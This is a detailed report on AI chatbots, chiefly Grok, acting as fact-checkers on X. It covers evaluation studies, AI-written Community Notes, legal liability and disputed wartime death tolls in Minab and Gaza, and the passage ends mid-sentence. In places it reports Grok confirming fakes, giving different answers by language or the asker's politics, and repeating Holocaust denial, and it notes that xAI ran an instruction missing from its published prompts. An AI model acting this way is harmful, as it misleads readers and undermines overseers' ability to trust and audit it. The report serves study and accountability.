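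|---|---|
| Giving the model vetted fact-checks | Tested on old claims, with a smaller trial on new ones |
| Declining or waiting | Partly tested in experiments; in use for AI-written notes |
| Checking sources before citing them | In use for AI-written notes, with no separate measure of its effect |
| One checked answer for everyone who asks | Proposed only |
| Corrections sent to people who saw a wrong answer | Proposed only |
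| Human ratings before display | Tested on X |
| Published prompts | In use, with known gaps |
| Full change logs and outside audits of the public bot | Proposed only |
| A choice of models | In use on X; partly tested in experiments |

### Vetted evidence

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and did not include Grok. Each model had to pick one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it lacked enough information. Some worked from memory and some could search the web. In another condition, the researchers also supplied the closest matches from a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles.

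These are the shares of claims on which three of the models chose PolitiFact's rating, with six summaries in the curated condition:

| Model | Memory only | Web search | Curated summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |

The models were close to useless when they answered from memory alone. A program that answered "False" every time would have matched PolitiFact on 31% of the claims. Web search helped OpenAI's models a great deal but not Google's, which almost never cited a page.

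The researchers' main measure was macro F1, which gives the six ratings equal weight. For a single rating, the score is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each of the six ratings, precision is the share of claims given the rating that were rated correctly, and recall is the share of claims deserving the rating that received it. F1 combines the two, and macro F1 is the average F1 across the six ratings, where 1 is a perfect score. Models built to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average than ordinary ones. Curated summaries raised scores by an average of 233%.

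That gain is less impressive than it sounds, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six for 98% of the claims. The model mainly had to recognize the matching article and copy its rating. This is a fair test of how a chatbot could handle a rumor that someone has already checked, but it reveals little about new claims. Professional fact-checkers also rarely rate claims "true", so a database of their articles would help less with accurate posts, which make up about half of the posts people ask Grok about.

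In a trial on new claims that began in February 2026, reporters at the charity Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about a rumor just before publishing a fact-check, then asked again afterwards. Over five months, Full Fact listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after it. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window corrected itself after the fact-check came out. For a fake image of Earth attributed to the Artemis II space mission, Grok and one Gemini model began citing Full Fact's article, but the other two Gemini models still called the image real.

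Five of the six later errors were repeats. In the sixth, Grok withdrew a remark it had wrongly attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor. The trial had no comparison group, so other outlets' reporting may have led to some of the corrections. Full Fact also did not give the number of correct first answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the lists. OpenAI objected that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the images.

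During the 2026 war in Iran, Grok drew on vetted evidence without anyone arranging it. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* counts 560 Grok replies, in 17 languages, that mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, between the first strikes on 28 February and the ceasefire on 8 April. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on the day before the war, 147 times on the first day and 214 times on the second. Nearly two-thirds of the mentions came in the first two days, when checked information was scarcest.

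The total is still small compared with demand. Grok posted 312 replies under one fake airport video in June 2025, more than half the number of replies that mentioned Factnameh in 40 days. A mention also doesn't prove that the reply was right. Factnameh traced key footage of the Minab school strike within hours, but Grok cited its findings to some users and told others that the footage was from Kabul or Peshawar.

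ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organizations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. Removing the block is simple, but people who get a finding from a chatbot may never visit the website of the organization that paid for the work. ASL19 also recommends ClaimReview, a format that labels the claim and the verdict in an article so that software can find them.

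### Declining or waiting

When nobody has checked a claim yet, the chatbot has to detect that it lacks the evidence. DeVerna and colleagues told models to answer "Not enough information" if the summaries they received were irrelevant. When the matching article was missing from the summaries, the models often gave a rating anyway. They also sometimes declined to give one when the article was included. The article was missing for only about 3% of the claims, and some of those answers may have been in the models' training data, so this is a rough test of whether models can detect missing evidence.

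Declining has a downside even when the chatbot does it well, because readers react to a refusal. In the first study by He and colleagues, an "Unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in true headlines slightly more than in false ones, which reduced discernment by 0.14 points. By that study's figures, always giving a definite verdict would reduce discernment by the same amount if the chatbot was right about 41% of the time. In the second study, refusals raised discernment by 0.85 points, as much as definite verdicts would if they were right about 66% of the time. By this measure, a chatbot should decline if its chance of being right is below 41% on the first study's figures, or below 66% on the second's. Accuracy on breaking news could well fall between these thresholds. Without search, Grok 4 correctly answered only 51% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news, though that figure is not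 strictly comparable with the thresholds.

An average change in trust also gives all errors the same weight. If Grok had declined to identify the video from Minab, nobody could have cited its answer as proof that the footage came from Peshawar. But the people already calling the strike a hoax would have gone unanswered, and some readers might have taken the refusal as support for their doubts. Declining is easiest to justify when a wrong verdict would do much more harm than no verdict.

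Waiting is a compromise that X's own AI note writer, the Community Writer, already uses. Miller and colleagues explain that the program can decline to write a note if it finds that a post needs no context or that good sources are lacking. If it considered the post within 45 minutes of publication, it can try again 45 minutes later. It reconsiders its undecided notes after one hour and again after three hours, and deletes those that raters seem likely to reject, based on early ratings.

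In June 2026 the program made a second attempt on 14,253 posts. It submitted notes on 1,117 of them, and 58 ended up with a displayed note. So waiting 45 minutes and trying again led to few corrections, although many of the posts presumably needed none.

The program is also far more selective than a chatbot in a thread can be, because people who tag Grok expect a reply. It drafted notes on 76,787 posts from the largest list that X supplies but submitted notes on only 8,981 of them, dropping the other 88%. The bot could reply that it can't tell yet, report what is already settled, and return later with a verdict, but no one has tested how people would respond. This would not have to delay most answers, since people usually tag Grok hours after the thread's opening post.

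### Sources and confidence

Fewer than a third of Grok's answers in threads name a source. Requiring a link would help readers only if the linked page supported the verdict. The Community Writer has a step that tests this for pictures and videos. A model receives screenshots of the post and of each source page, and if the draft note calls a video old, the source has to show the exact footage. A check like this would probably have rejected the 2014 NBC report that Grok offered as proof that the school in Minab was in Peshawar. Miller and colleagues do not report how many errors the step prevents.

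Showing sources can also start a dispute about them. When OpenAI's search models checked PolitiFact claims, NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources they cited as generally credible, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. But the sources leaned left even without PolitiFact. The study measured lean by audience, counting a site as left-leaning if Democrats shared its links on Twitter more than Republicans did. A conservative who sees such a list may distrust a correct verdict. An operator could balance the list by adding outlets popular with Republicans, but if those outlets were less reliable, the answers would get worse.

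A chatbot can easily include a statement of confidence, but making that statement meaningful is hard because the models Lenz Research compared were highly confident most of the time, whether or not they agreed. How often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly may be more informative. If Grok had drafted several answers about the fake airport before replying, the conflict among them would have been a warning. This approach would miss any error the model makes every time.

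### One answer for everyone who asks

X could also have Grok give everyone who asks about a post the same verdict. This would not by itself make the verdict more accurate. At Grok's error rate on the fake airport video before the Community Note, about 31 of 100 people who asked separately would have received a false confirmation. If all 100 had received the same unchecked answer, the average would have been the same, but with a 31% chance that everyone received a false confirmation and a 69% chance that no one did.

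The advantage is that the operator can afford to check one answer carefully. Suppose Grok drafted 11 answers and used the majority view. If each had an independent 31% chance of confirming the fake, the chance that six or more would do so is:

P(6 or more of 11) ≈ 0.09

That is less than a third of the original risk, and 11 drafts would take far less computing than 312 separate replies. The estimate is optimistic, because drafts that rely on the same misleading posts will tend to be wrong together. A person could review the most requested answers, which people can already easily identify from the public dashboard of fact-check requests.

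A shared verdict would also stop the bot from telling English speakers that a video shows Israel and Arabic speakers that it shows Gaza, or from adapting its answer to the politics of whoever asks. It would suit the question "is this true?" better than follow-up questions, which need individual replies. The operator would have to update the verdict as evidence arrived, or the bot would repeat an early mistake to everyone who asked for the rest of the day.

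Updating the verdict would not reach people who had already read the old one. In one widely shared reply in French, Grok wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the reply was still online two days later and had a million views. According to DW, Grok later acknowledged that the post was wrong and had been deleted. Deleting the post did not tell earlier readers that it was wrong.

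X counts the views on each reply, so it could probably identify the accounts that loaded a wrong one and send them a correction. Usually only a few accounts would need one, since most of Grok's replies get few views. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could undo the effect of a misleading conversation, which is some reason to expect such notices to work. But the notices would not reach people who had seen only a screenshot, and they would introduce the false claim to some users who had scrolled past the reply without reading it.

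### Ratings before display

Li, De and colleagues (2025) argued in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that AI could write Community Notes as long as people alone decided which ones to display. Under their proposal, AI and human notes would go into the same pool, under the same rating rule. Raters could also explain their objections in their own words, and the model would use those explanations to revise the note.

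In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested AI-written notes on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared 1,614 notes published by their program with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. The raters could see which notes came from AI.

X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. However, X let AI programs write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so people usually wrote first. The AI notes also received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes, and X's scoring method holds back notes with few ratings. Raters rejected 1.1% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human notes.

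Individual ratings avoid some of this problem. Li and Bakker scored "Helpful" as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0, and used X's estimate of each rater's viewpoint, which is negative for people who rate like the left and positive for those who rate like the right. Their model gives the advantage of AI notes as:

advantage ≈ 0.104 − 0.087 × viewpoint − 0.190 × viewpoint²

Raters in the center and at −0.5 on the left scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. The advantage shrank to 0.01 at 0.5 on the right, and according to the formula, raters beyond about 0.55 would score human notes higher.

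When the researchers kept only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes again had higher average helpfulness scores, 0.21 compared with 0.18. The difference in how many would have qualified for display was too small to distinguish from chance. The program did best on health and conspiracy theories, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which have caused many of Grok's most visible failures.

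Raters judge whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true. Some evidence suggests that the two go together. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. Those notes predate AI writers, though, and health is a subject with unusually good sources.

The main drawback is the time raters must spend. A note needs about ten ratings to qualify for display, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. Rating just Grok's English-language fact-checks, each one separately, would take about 440,000 ratings a day. The 42,521 raters in the field test, who were also rating other notes, supplied about a quarter of that number in three months. Ratings are therefore practical only for verdicts that many people will see, and they would work best with one shared answer per post.

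The Community Writer uses raters' time efficiently because it filters out weak drafts and deletes failing notes early. It produced about half of the displayed notes with only 22% of all ratings. Of the ratings given to its notes, 29% went to notes that X displayed, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers.

### Separation from the owner

Ratings limit the owner's influence over what appears, but an owner can still decide how the model writes. xAI's public prompts are a weak safeguard, since the company has run at least one instruction that was missing from them. The Community Writer is more open, because SpaceXAI released its code and the full prompts for its two writing models. The program also runs outside the company's internal systems, through the same public interface as its competitors. But readers can't tell from a published prompt how the company trained the model.

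The company froze the program's code, settings and models for the four weeks of June 2026 that Miller and colleagues measured, so that the results would describe one stable system. Outsiders who test Grok in threads have no assurance that it stays the same during their tests. A dated log of every change to the model, the prompt and the search tools would let them trace a shift in the answers to its cause, even if some of the contents stayed secret. However, people who want to manipulate the bot would read the log too.

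An outside audit has to test the version the public uses, or companies can object to the results. Google and OpenAI objected to Full Fact's audit on these grounds, and X did not respond. Full Fact notes that no independent body systematically evaluates whether these services are accurate and consistent, and it is developing a benchmark. Auditors could test an in-thread chatbot by tagging its account under a fixed set of true and false posts, but these tags would be public, and the company could recognize them. Testing an exact copy of the bot would avoid this, if the company agreed to provide one.

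Competition between models also limits what any one owner can do. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the qualification process for AI note writers, 32 had gone on to publish a note, and 19 of those were still active, including several that belong to the Community Writer. In threads, users can already tag Perplexity instead of Grok. But having a choice also lets people pick the chatbot they expect to agree with them, as most participants did when He and colleagues offered them a left-leaning and a right-leaning one.

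### Who answers for a false reply

A German court has held xAI responsible for a reply from Grok. On 6 August 2025, the bot answered a user with a list of organizations it described as heavily dependent on state money, and claimed that Campact, a campaigning association, got a high share of its funding from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money. On 23 September, the regional court in Hamburg prohibited xAI from spreading the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025).

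The court rejected the idea that users discount a statement because AI wrote it. Grok describes its answers as based on facts, so the judges expected users to give them particular weight. They found xAI liable because it operates the account and had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that xAI had to show the claim was true because it was damaging, and that xAI made no submission on the point.

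The order is a preliminary injunction, which xAI could challenge. Only a judgment in the main proceedings could set a precedent, and those were still pending when heise online's *LG Hamburg* reported on the case. After the order, heise asked Grok about Campact's funding and got a correct answer. The order came 48 days after the original reply, which was still online, so such a lawsuit is much too slow to protect people who read a false verdict during an argument. The lawsuit may still lead operators to take more care with claims about named people and organizations, or to decline more questions about them.

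A Munich court has since ordered a similar remedy for a different product. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, it prohibited a company from spreading false claims that another business ran scams. According to the published text on Gesetze Bayern (2026), Bavaria's legal database, the claims appeared in an AI overview, which is shown above search results and seen only by the person searching.

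The Paris prosecutor's criminal investigation of X and Musk includes Grok's denial of crimes against humanity, Newsday reported in 2026. This part of the investigation concerns the reply about Auschwitz. An ordinary mistake about a video or a statistic would not fall under the same law.

The European Union's Digital Services Act instead requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that X's duty to assess risks covers Grok because the chatbot is part of the platform. In January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions. The announcement emphasizes illegal content, above all sexualized images of real people,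 and does not mention wrong fact-checks.

X has published three annual risk reports under the act, and none assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok, and that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which built-in services to leave out. The investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that the Commission brought ChatGPT, a stand-alone chatbot, under the act's stricter rules on 31 August. ChatGPT had until the end of November to comply.

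## Disputed numbers such as death tolls

Source checks, repeated drafts and human ratings work best when a post has one right verdict. A post about a disputed number may not have one, because informed sources give different figures depending on their access, timing, definitions or methods. In wartime, the most common example is a death toll. A bot that treats a death toll as simply true or false can mislead people even when it quotes a real source.

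### Why the total for one school kept changing

Hours after missiles hit the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, Iran's state broadcaster reported 40 dead, while a news agency quoted the local governor's figure of 51 students. A resident told AP (2026) that hospital doctors put the number of bodies there at 108 or more that evening, and warned that the true figure was probably higher. Airwars cites an education ministry official who gave a total of 149 students on 1 March. Dawn's *Death toll from girls’ school attack in Iran surges to 148* (2026) was published the next day. By 4 March, the governor's figure was 165, according to Misbar's *Investigating Israeli Claims of an Iranian Missile Strike on Minab School* (2026), and state media were reporting 168.

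Timing probably explains most of the early rise, since rescuers were still searching the rubble. A chatbot that answered "51" on the first afternoon and "149" the next day could have reported the official toll correctly both times, but without dates the two answers seem to contradict each other.

On 9 April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156. The explosions had torn many bodies apart, and officials could not identify about 40% of them at first, according to a spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission. Many identifications required DNA tests. Early tallies may therefore have counted some victims twice.

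Even the lower total depends on a definition. Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026) gives the breakdown that state media published on 28 April:

73 boys + 47 girls + 26 teachers + 7 parents + 1 bus driver + 1 pharmacy technician = 155

The prosecutor's total included the same groups and a six-month-old fetus, which makes 156.

Some sources confuse the total with the number of children. The subtitle of Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026) refers to 167 dead students, but the publisher's introduction gives 168 dead, 110 of them students. ASL19 was still giving 160 children and five staff more than four months after the official breakdown listed 120 students. Grok often cited ASL19's fact-checking service on Minab. The service had correctly traced the footage, but a source that is reliable on where a video was filmed can be out of date on how many people died. IranWire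 notes that officials also kept describing the place as a girls' school, although boys turned out to be among the dead. Boys outnumber girls in the April breakdown.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. Iran kept out most foreign journalists and shut down the internet, and AP found that victims' families feared retribution for speaking. On 4 March, DW cited a UN report of about 150 deaths and a state media report of at least 165, and noted that neither figure could be confirmed independently. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gave a similar warning about the official toll of 168. Human Rights Watch confirmed at least 57 names, 48 of which appeared to be children's, according to Inkstick. This did not contradict the official toll, because the 57 included only names that an outside group could confirm.

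Airwars narrowed the gap by collecting names. When an official releases a name, the group looks for an independent source before adding that person to its minimum count. In October 2026 that minimum was 157 people, all named, including 123 children. AP gives the group's full range as 157 to 168. A passage further down the same Airwars page, apparently left over from an earlier version, gives a minimum of 152 people, including 117 children. A chatbot that retrieved only that passage could quote Airwars accurately but give an outdated count.

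Iran's government had an interest in a high toll. Its negotiators called their team "Minab 168", and its footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins weeks after the prosecutor had lowered the number. But a source with an interest can still be roughly right. The authorities reduced their own total, and Airwars' list of names came within two of the reduced figure. Even the earlier official total of 168 was only about 7% above Airwars' minimum, although Dawn notes that some reports had put the toll above 175.

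The old total still appeared in news coverage after a UN fact-finding mission published its findings on the Minab strike on 17 September. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) cited Iranian authorities for a toll of more than 150, including about 120 schoolchildren. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, wrote that the strike had reportedly killed more than 120 children. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) repeated state media's figure of 168. It also gave the mission's own figure of at least 178 civilian deaths, but that covered two strikes. Reuters reports that the other strike killed and wounded 22 civilians. If the 22 includes both the dead and the wounded, at least 156 of the 178 died in Minab.

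### Gaza's official count and a household survey

In Gaza the gap between counts is much larger, mainly because of differences in method. The health ministry publishes lists with each dead person's ID number, name, sex and age. *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict* used those ID numbers to match 28,185 deaths on the list of 30 June 2024 with UN records. Outsiders can check these entries, but the ministry can list only the deaths it learns about. According to UN Women (2026), the collapse of the health system and basic infrastructure has severely disrupted death registration.

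*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) estimates 75,200 violent deaths by 5 January 2025, based on a household survey rather than the ministry's records. A Palestinian polling organization conducted the survey for the researchers and asked respondents to list the household members who had been killed. Each person in the sample represented a certain number of people in Gaza, Daily Sabah explains. The ministry's total on that date was 49,090, Middle East Eye reports.

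The sample contained 9,729 people in 2,000 households, according to Palestine Chronicle's *Over 75,000 Killed in 15 Months*, an article from a pro-Palestinian outlet. Suppose each of them represented 200 residents. The estimate would then rest on 376 reported deaths, and chance alone would give it a margin of error of about 10%:

1.96 / √376 ≈ 0.10

The real margin of error is probably wider, because one strike can kill several people in a household. But even if the estimate were 20% too high, the true number would be about 60,000, well above the ministry's count.

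A survey has its own sources of error. If a strike kills a whole household, nobody is left to answer, which makes the estimate too low. Respondents could also exaggerate. Women, children and the elderly made up 56.2% of the violent deaths in the survey, which Ayyub (2026) reports was roughly in line with the ministry's data. This suggests that both sources describe the same pattern of killing, though it can't confirm the total.

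The survey also estimated 16,300 deaths from other causes, such as disease. Palestine Chronicle reports that 8,540 of these were excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the normal pre-war level. The official toll has since risen to 74,812, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026), from the Palestinian news agency. Several different totals can therefore answer the question of how many people have died:

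| What the total includes | Up to | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry's count | 5 January 2025 | 49,090 |
| Survey: violent deaths | 5 January 2025 | 75,200 |
| Survey: violent and excess non-violent deaths | 5 January 2025 | 83,740 |
| Survey: deaths from all causes | 5 January 2025 | 91,500 |
| Official toll | 5 December 2026 | 74,812 |

None of the survey's totals includes another 12,200 people who were missing. The second row is the number of people the fighting killed, and the third is closer to the war's full human toll. The fourth includes people who would have died in peacetime, so presenting it as the number killed would be misleading.

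The last row is close to the second, but the two are 23 months apart. A reader who saw them without dates could conclude that the official count and the survey agree. A different mistake would be to add the official increase since January 2025 to the survey's estimate:

75,200 + (74,812 − 49,090) = 100,922

Some of the deaths that officials added later may have happened before January 2025, in which case the survey already covers them. But the official count may also have missed later deaths. A post's claim that the war has killed 100,000 people is therefore plausible but not established, and a chatbot that rated it true or false would be overconfident.

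Percentages need the same care because the same gap can be expressed as two different figures. The ministry's count was 35% below the survey's estimate, which means the estimate was 53% above the ministry's count.

### Estimating deaths from overlapping lists

A January 2025 study in the medical journal *The Lancet* had already found a large undercount, using lists instead of a household survey. Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* as a capture-recapture analysis of deaths from traumatic injury in the first nine months of the war. Biologists use the same method to count animals, by marking and releasing the ones they catch and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

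With deaths, each list of names serves as a catch. Suppose one list has 600 names, another has 500, and 300 people are on both. The estimated total is:

600 × 500 / 300 = 1,000

The first list contains 300 of the 500 people on the second, or 60%. If its 600 names are also 60% of everyone who died, then 1,000 people died. The two lists together name 800 different people, so about 200 of the dead are on neither.

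This works only if the lists are independent, so that being on one does not change a person's chance of being on the other. Suppose 1,000 people died and both lists drew on the same social media posts. Well-publicized deaths would tend to appear on both, and the overlap might be 400 instead of 300. The estimate would then fall to 750. If one list came from hospitals and the other mainly covered people who never reached a hospital, the overlap might be only 200, and the estimate would rise to 1,500.

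Matching errors matter too. If different spellings hid 30 of the 300 shared names, the estimate would be 1,111.

A third list helps when two lists may not be independent. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* used two lists that both drew on social media, so the researchers could not assume independence. With three lists, a person can appear in seven combinations, such as on the first and third only. Researchers can model the sizes of these seven groups, allowing pairs of lists to overlap more or less than chance would predict, and then estimate how many people are on no list. The Sudan study had three lists for only part of its period. The researchers also warned that all the lists may have had too little coverage to detect deaths in small towns, and adding lists with the same gap would not solve this problem.

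The *Lancet* study found that the Gaza ministry had probably undercounted deaths by 41%, according to Common Dreams. That means the ministry had recorded about 59 of every 100 deaths, so the true toll would have been about 69% higher than the official one. Common Dreams applies this to roughly the first year and a half of the war, which can't be right, because the study came out 15 months after the war began. A chatbot that relied on the article would apply the 41% figure to the wrong period.

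The two studies used different methods and covered different periods, but both found that the ministry had missed more than a third of violent deaths. Together, they are stronger evidence of an undercount than either is alone.

### What chatbots do with such numbers

The best-known test of a chatbot on death tolls is now old, dating from a 2023 preprint. Steinert and Kazenwadel asked ChatGPT how many people had died in particular air strikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish ones. Its estimates changed with the language and tended to be lower in the attacker's language, probably because the model had learned from each side's media.

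That version of ChatGPT answered from memory. A chatbot with web search can find the latest count, but the language of the question may still affect which pages it reads. In the Stanford audit, chatbots asked questions in Hindi relied heavily on English pages and made more mistakes. With Minab, one search might return the April breakdown and another might return a later report that still used 168. Each answer could have a genuine source, and a user who saw only one would not know the other existed.

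To test for this, researchers could ask a chatbot about the same strike in several languages on the same day and record each number it gives, with its date and source. They would also need a different scoring rule from the accuracy tests described earlier. A question based on a single news article has one correct option, so a chatbot that gave a newer or better count could lose the point. A fairer rule would accept any current count that the chatbot attributed and dated correctly.

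Repetition can mislead a chatbot. Ten articles that quote Iranian state media's figure of 168 all repeat the same count. If the chatbot treats each article as separate confirmation, it will favor the number that spread most widely, which is often an early one. Tracing each figure to whoever did the counting would avoid this, though it takes longer than reading search results.

### A short reply about Minab

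Suppose that on 4 March 2026 someone tagged Grok under a post claiming that a strike on a school in Minab had killed 165 girls. A bare "true" would have confirmed that the strike happened, that 165 people died and that all of them were girls. The first claim was well supported, the second was an official figure that nobody outside Iran could check, and the third was wrong. A bare "false" would have been worse, because some users were already claiming that the footage came from another country and that no school had been hit. A more useful reply would have been:

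> Missiles hit a school in Minab on 28 February, and verified videos show the destruction. Iranian state media report at least 165 dead, and a UN report gives about 150. Neither total has been independently confirmed as of 4 March. The dead include adults and boys.

This reply has fewer than 50 words. It begins with what the evidence had established, so a reader who stops after one sentence still learns that the strike was real. It also gives the source and date of each number, which makes a later screenshot less misleading. The bot should have included the last sentence only if it had a source with a breakdown of the victims. The reply doesn't need to address who fired the missiles, which is a separate question.

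By December 2026 the same question deserved a firmer answer:

> The strike killed about 155 people, including roughly 120 children, both boys and girls. In April, Iran counted 155 dead, or 156 including a fetus. By October, Airwars had identified at least 157 victims by name. The figure of 165 was an early official total.

Not every question about a contested figure needs this much detail. What matters is whether the claim would be true under every credible count:

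| Claim made in December 2026 | Suitable verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 children died in Minab | True | Iran counted 120 students and Airwars 123 children |
| 168 children died in Minab | False | 168 was an early total that included adults |
| 168 people died in Minab | Probably too high | Iran lowered the figure, but it is still the top of Airwars' range |
| The war in Gaza has killed more than 70,000 people | True | The official toll is higher, and the survey's estimate was higher by January 2025 |

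A chatbot can give a one-word verdict on the first and last claims even though the exact totals remain in dispute. Answering "the figures are contested" each time would create doubt about things that the available counts agree on.

### When a range is fair

One objection to ranges is that they create false balance. If a government can lower the bottom of the range just by disputing a death toll it dislikes, the chatbot rewards denial. The chatbot can avoid this by basing the range on the quality of the counts, not on the number of parties with an opinion. On 2 March, for example, neither the United States nor Israel had confirmed a strike on the school, and Israel's military said it was not aware of one. That statement described what the military knew and was not a count of zero deaths, so it gave no reason to lower the estimate.

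The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records deaths in wars around the world, uses rules of this kind. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) describes how the program gives each event a low, best and high estimate. If a trusted source gives the only figure, all three are the same, which was the case for 76% of 293,658 events. If the source is biased but credible, the low estimate is zero, the best is a conservative figure and the high is the source's best estimate. If it is unclear whether one person died or was injured or captured, the three estimates are 0, 0 and 1.

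A chatbot should not copy these rules directly, because "between 0 and 165 dead" would have suggested that perhaps nobody died in Minab, when videos showed a destroyed school. The number of confirmed names is a better lower limit for readers. Once Human Rights Watch had published its findings, a bot could have written that outsiders had confirmed at least 57 names and that Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. That wide range would have shown how little anyone could check at the time. By October, Airwars' range was much narrower, at 157 to 168, because the group had found more names.

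A single figure can also suggest too much certainty. When the Uppsala program gives the same number for its low, best and high estimates, it is relying on a single trusted report, which may not be exact. Often there is no better count because researchers cannot safely reach the area. *Measuring conflict related mortality in ten countries* reviewed research in and around the Middle East and found that 34 of 47 survey reports mentioned security problems that had kept researchers out of some areas or caused them to lose data.

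For Gaza, the same approach gives a range that is not centered on the official toll. Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues note that some critics have suggested the ministry inflates its figures for political reasons, but that recent studies found no evidence of systematic over-reporting. The household survey and the capture-recapture study both point to a higher number. A chatbot that added an equal margin below the official toll to seem neutral would invent a lower estimate that neither study supports.

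## Claims about who was responsible and what they intended

A reply about the number of dead in Minab can leave out who fired the missiles, but many people in these arguments want to know exactly that. ASL19 lists responsibility as another point of dispute on social media, alongside the one over where the footage came from. Suppose someone posts, "The US deliberately bombed a girls' school. This is a war crime", and a doubter asks Grok whether it is true. The post makes claims about what happened, who did it, what they knew, what they meant to do and which legal label fits. Different evidence bears on each:

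| Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Footage with a known place and date, satellite images, lists of victims |
| Who did it? | Weapon fragments, known arsenals, strike records, admissions |
| What did they know? | Target files, maps, earlier warnings, what was visible from the air |
| What did they mean to do? | Orders, internal messages, public statements, a pattern of similar acts |
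| Which label applies? | The legal or moral rule, applied to the other four answers |

Evidence of who was responsible may not show what they intended. Investigators can use a missile fragment to identify the country that fired it, but not to determine whether the people who chose the target knew that children were inside.

A user who asks a chatbot "Is this true?" about a post is asking for one verdict on all its claims. Suppose a careful person is 99% sure that a missile hit the school and 95% sure that the US fired it, but sees only a 10% chance that the planners knew it was a school and meant to hit it. The post as a whole then has at most a 10% chance of being true. If the bot answers "true", it also endorses the accusation of intent, but if it answers "false", people who deny the strike can quote it. "Mixed" is safer, but readers can't tell from it which part is wrong.

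Judging only the central claim, as Wack and Warren instructed their second model to do, doesn't solve the problem either, because people in the argument disagree about which claim is central. One person thinks it is that a missile killed children, while another thinks it is that the killing was deliberate.

### Who hit the school in Minab

Iran's ambassador to the UN, Ali Bahreini, said that the US and Israel had deliberately attacked the school, according to JURIST's *UN demands investigation into US-Israeli strike on Iranian girls’ school* (2026). His statement makes one claim about who was responsible and another about intent, and the two have since held up to different degrees.

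Israel's military told Human Rights Watch (2026) that it was "not aware" of any Israeli strikes in the area. According to CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* (2026), a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, told reporters he was not aware of an American strike there either. The evidence so far supports the denial of an Israeli role. Two sources told CBS News that Israel was not operating near the school, and the later investigations attribute the strike to American forces.

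Israeli accounts on social media claimed that a misfired Iranian missile had hit the school, and shared a photograph of the supposed failed launch. Misbar matched the photograph to Zanjan, in northwestern Iran, at least 1,300 kilometers from Minab. The accounts also quoted Iranian officials who had supposedly admitted the misfire, but the quotations came from Telegram channels with a history of opposing the Iranian government. Misbar's check removed the main evidence for the misfire claim but did not prove who was responsible. On 4 March, a bot could have told users that the photograph was unrelated, but blaming the US would have been a guess.

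Four days later, the Iranian news agency Mehr published a video of a missile hitting a Revolutionary Guard facility near the school. Several weapons experts identified the missile as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the US is known to have among the countries then fighting. Iranian state media also displayed missile fragments. TIME (2026) could not verify their origin, although experts consulted by other news organizations found parts consistent with a Tomahawk.

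The video identifies the attacker only indirectly, because it shows a strike on the base and not on the school. Suppose a reader starts with a 60% chance that the US hit the school, 20% for Israel and 20% for an Iranian misfire. An American missile landing next door is likely if the US also hit the school (say 80%), but much less likely if the school was Israel's doing (10%) or an accident of Iran's (5%). The chance that the US was responsible then rises to:

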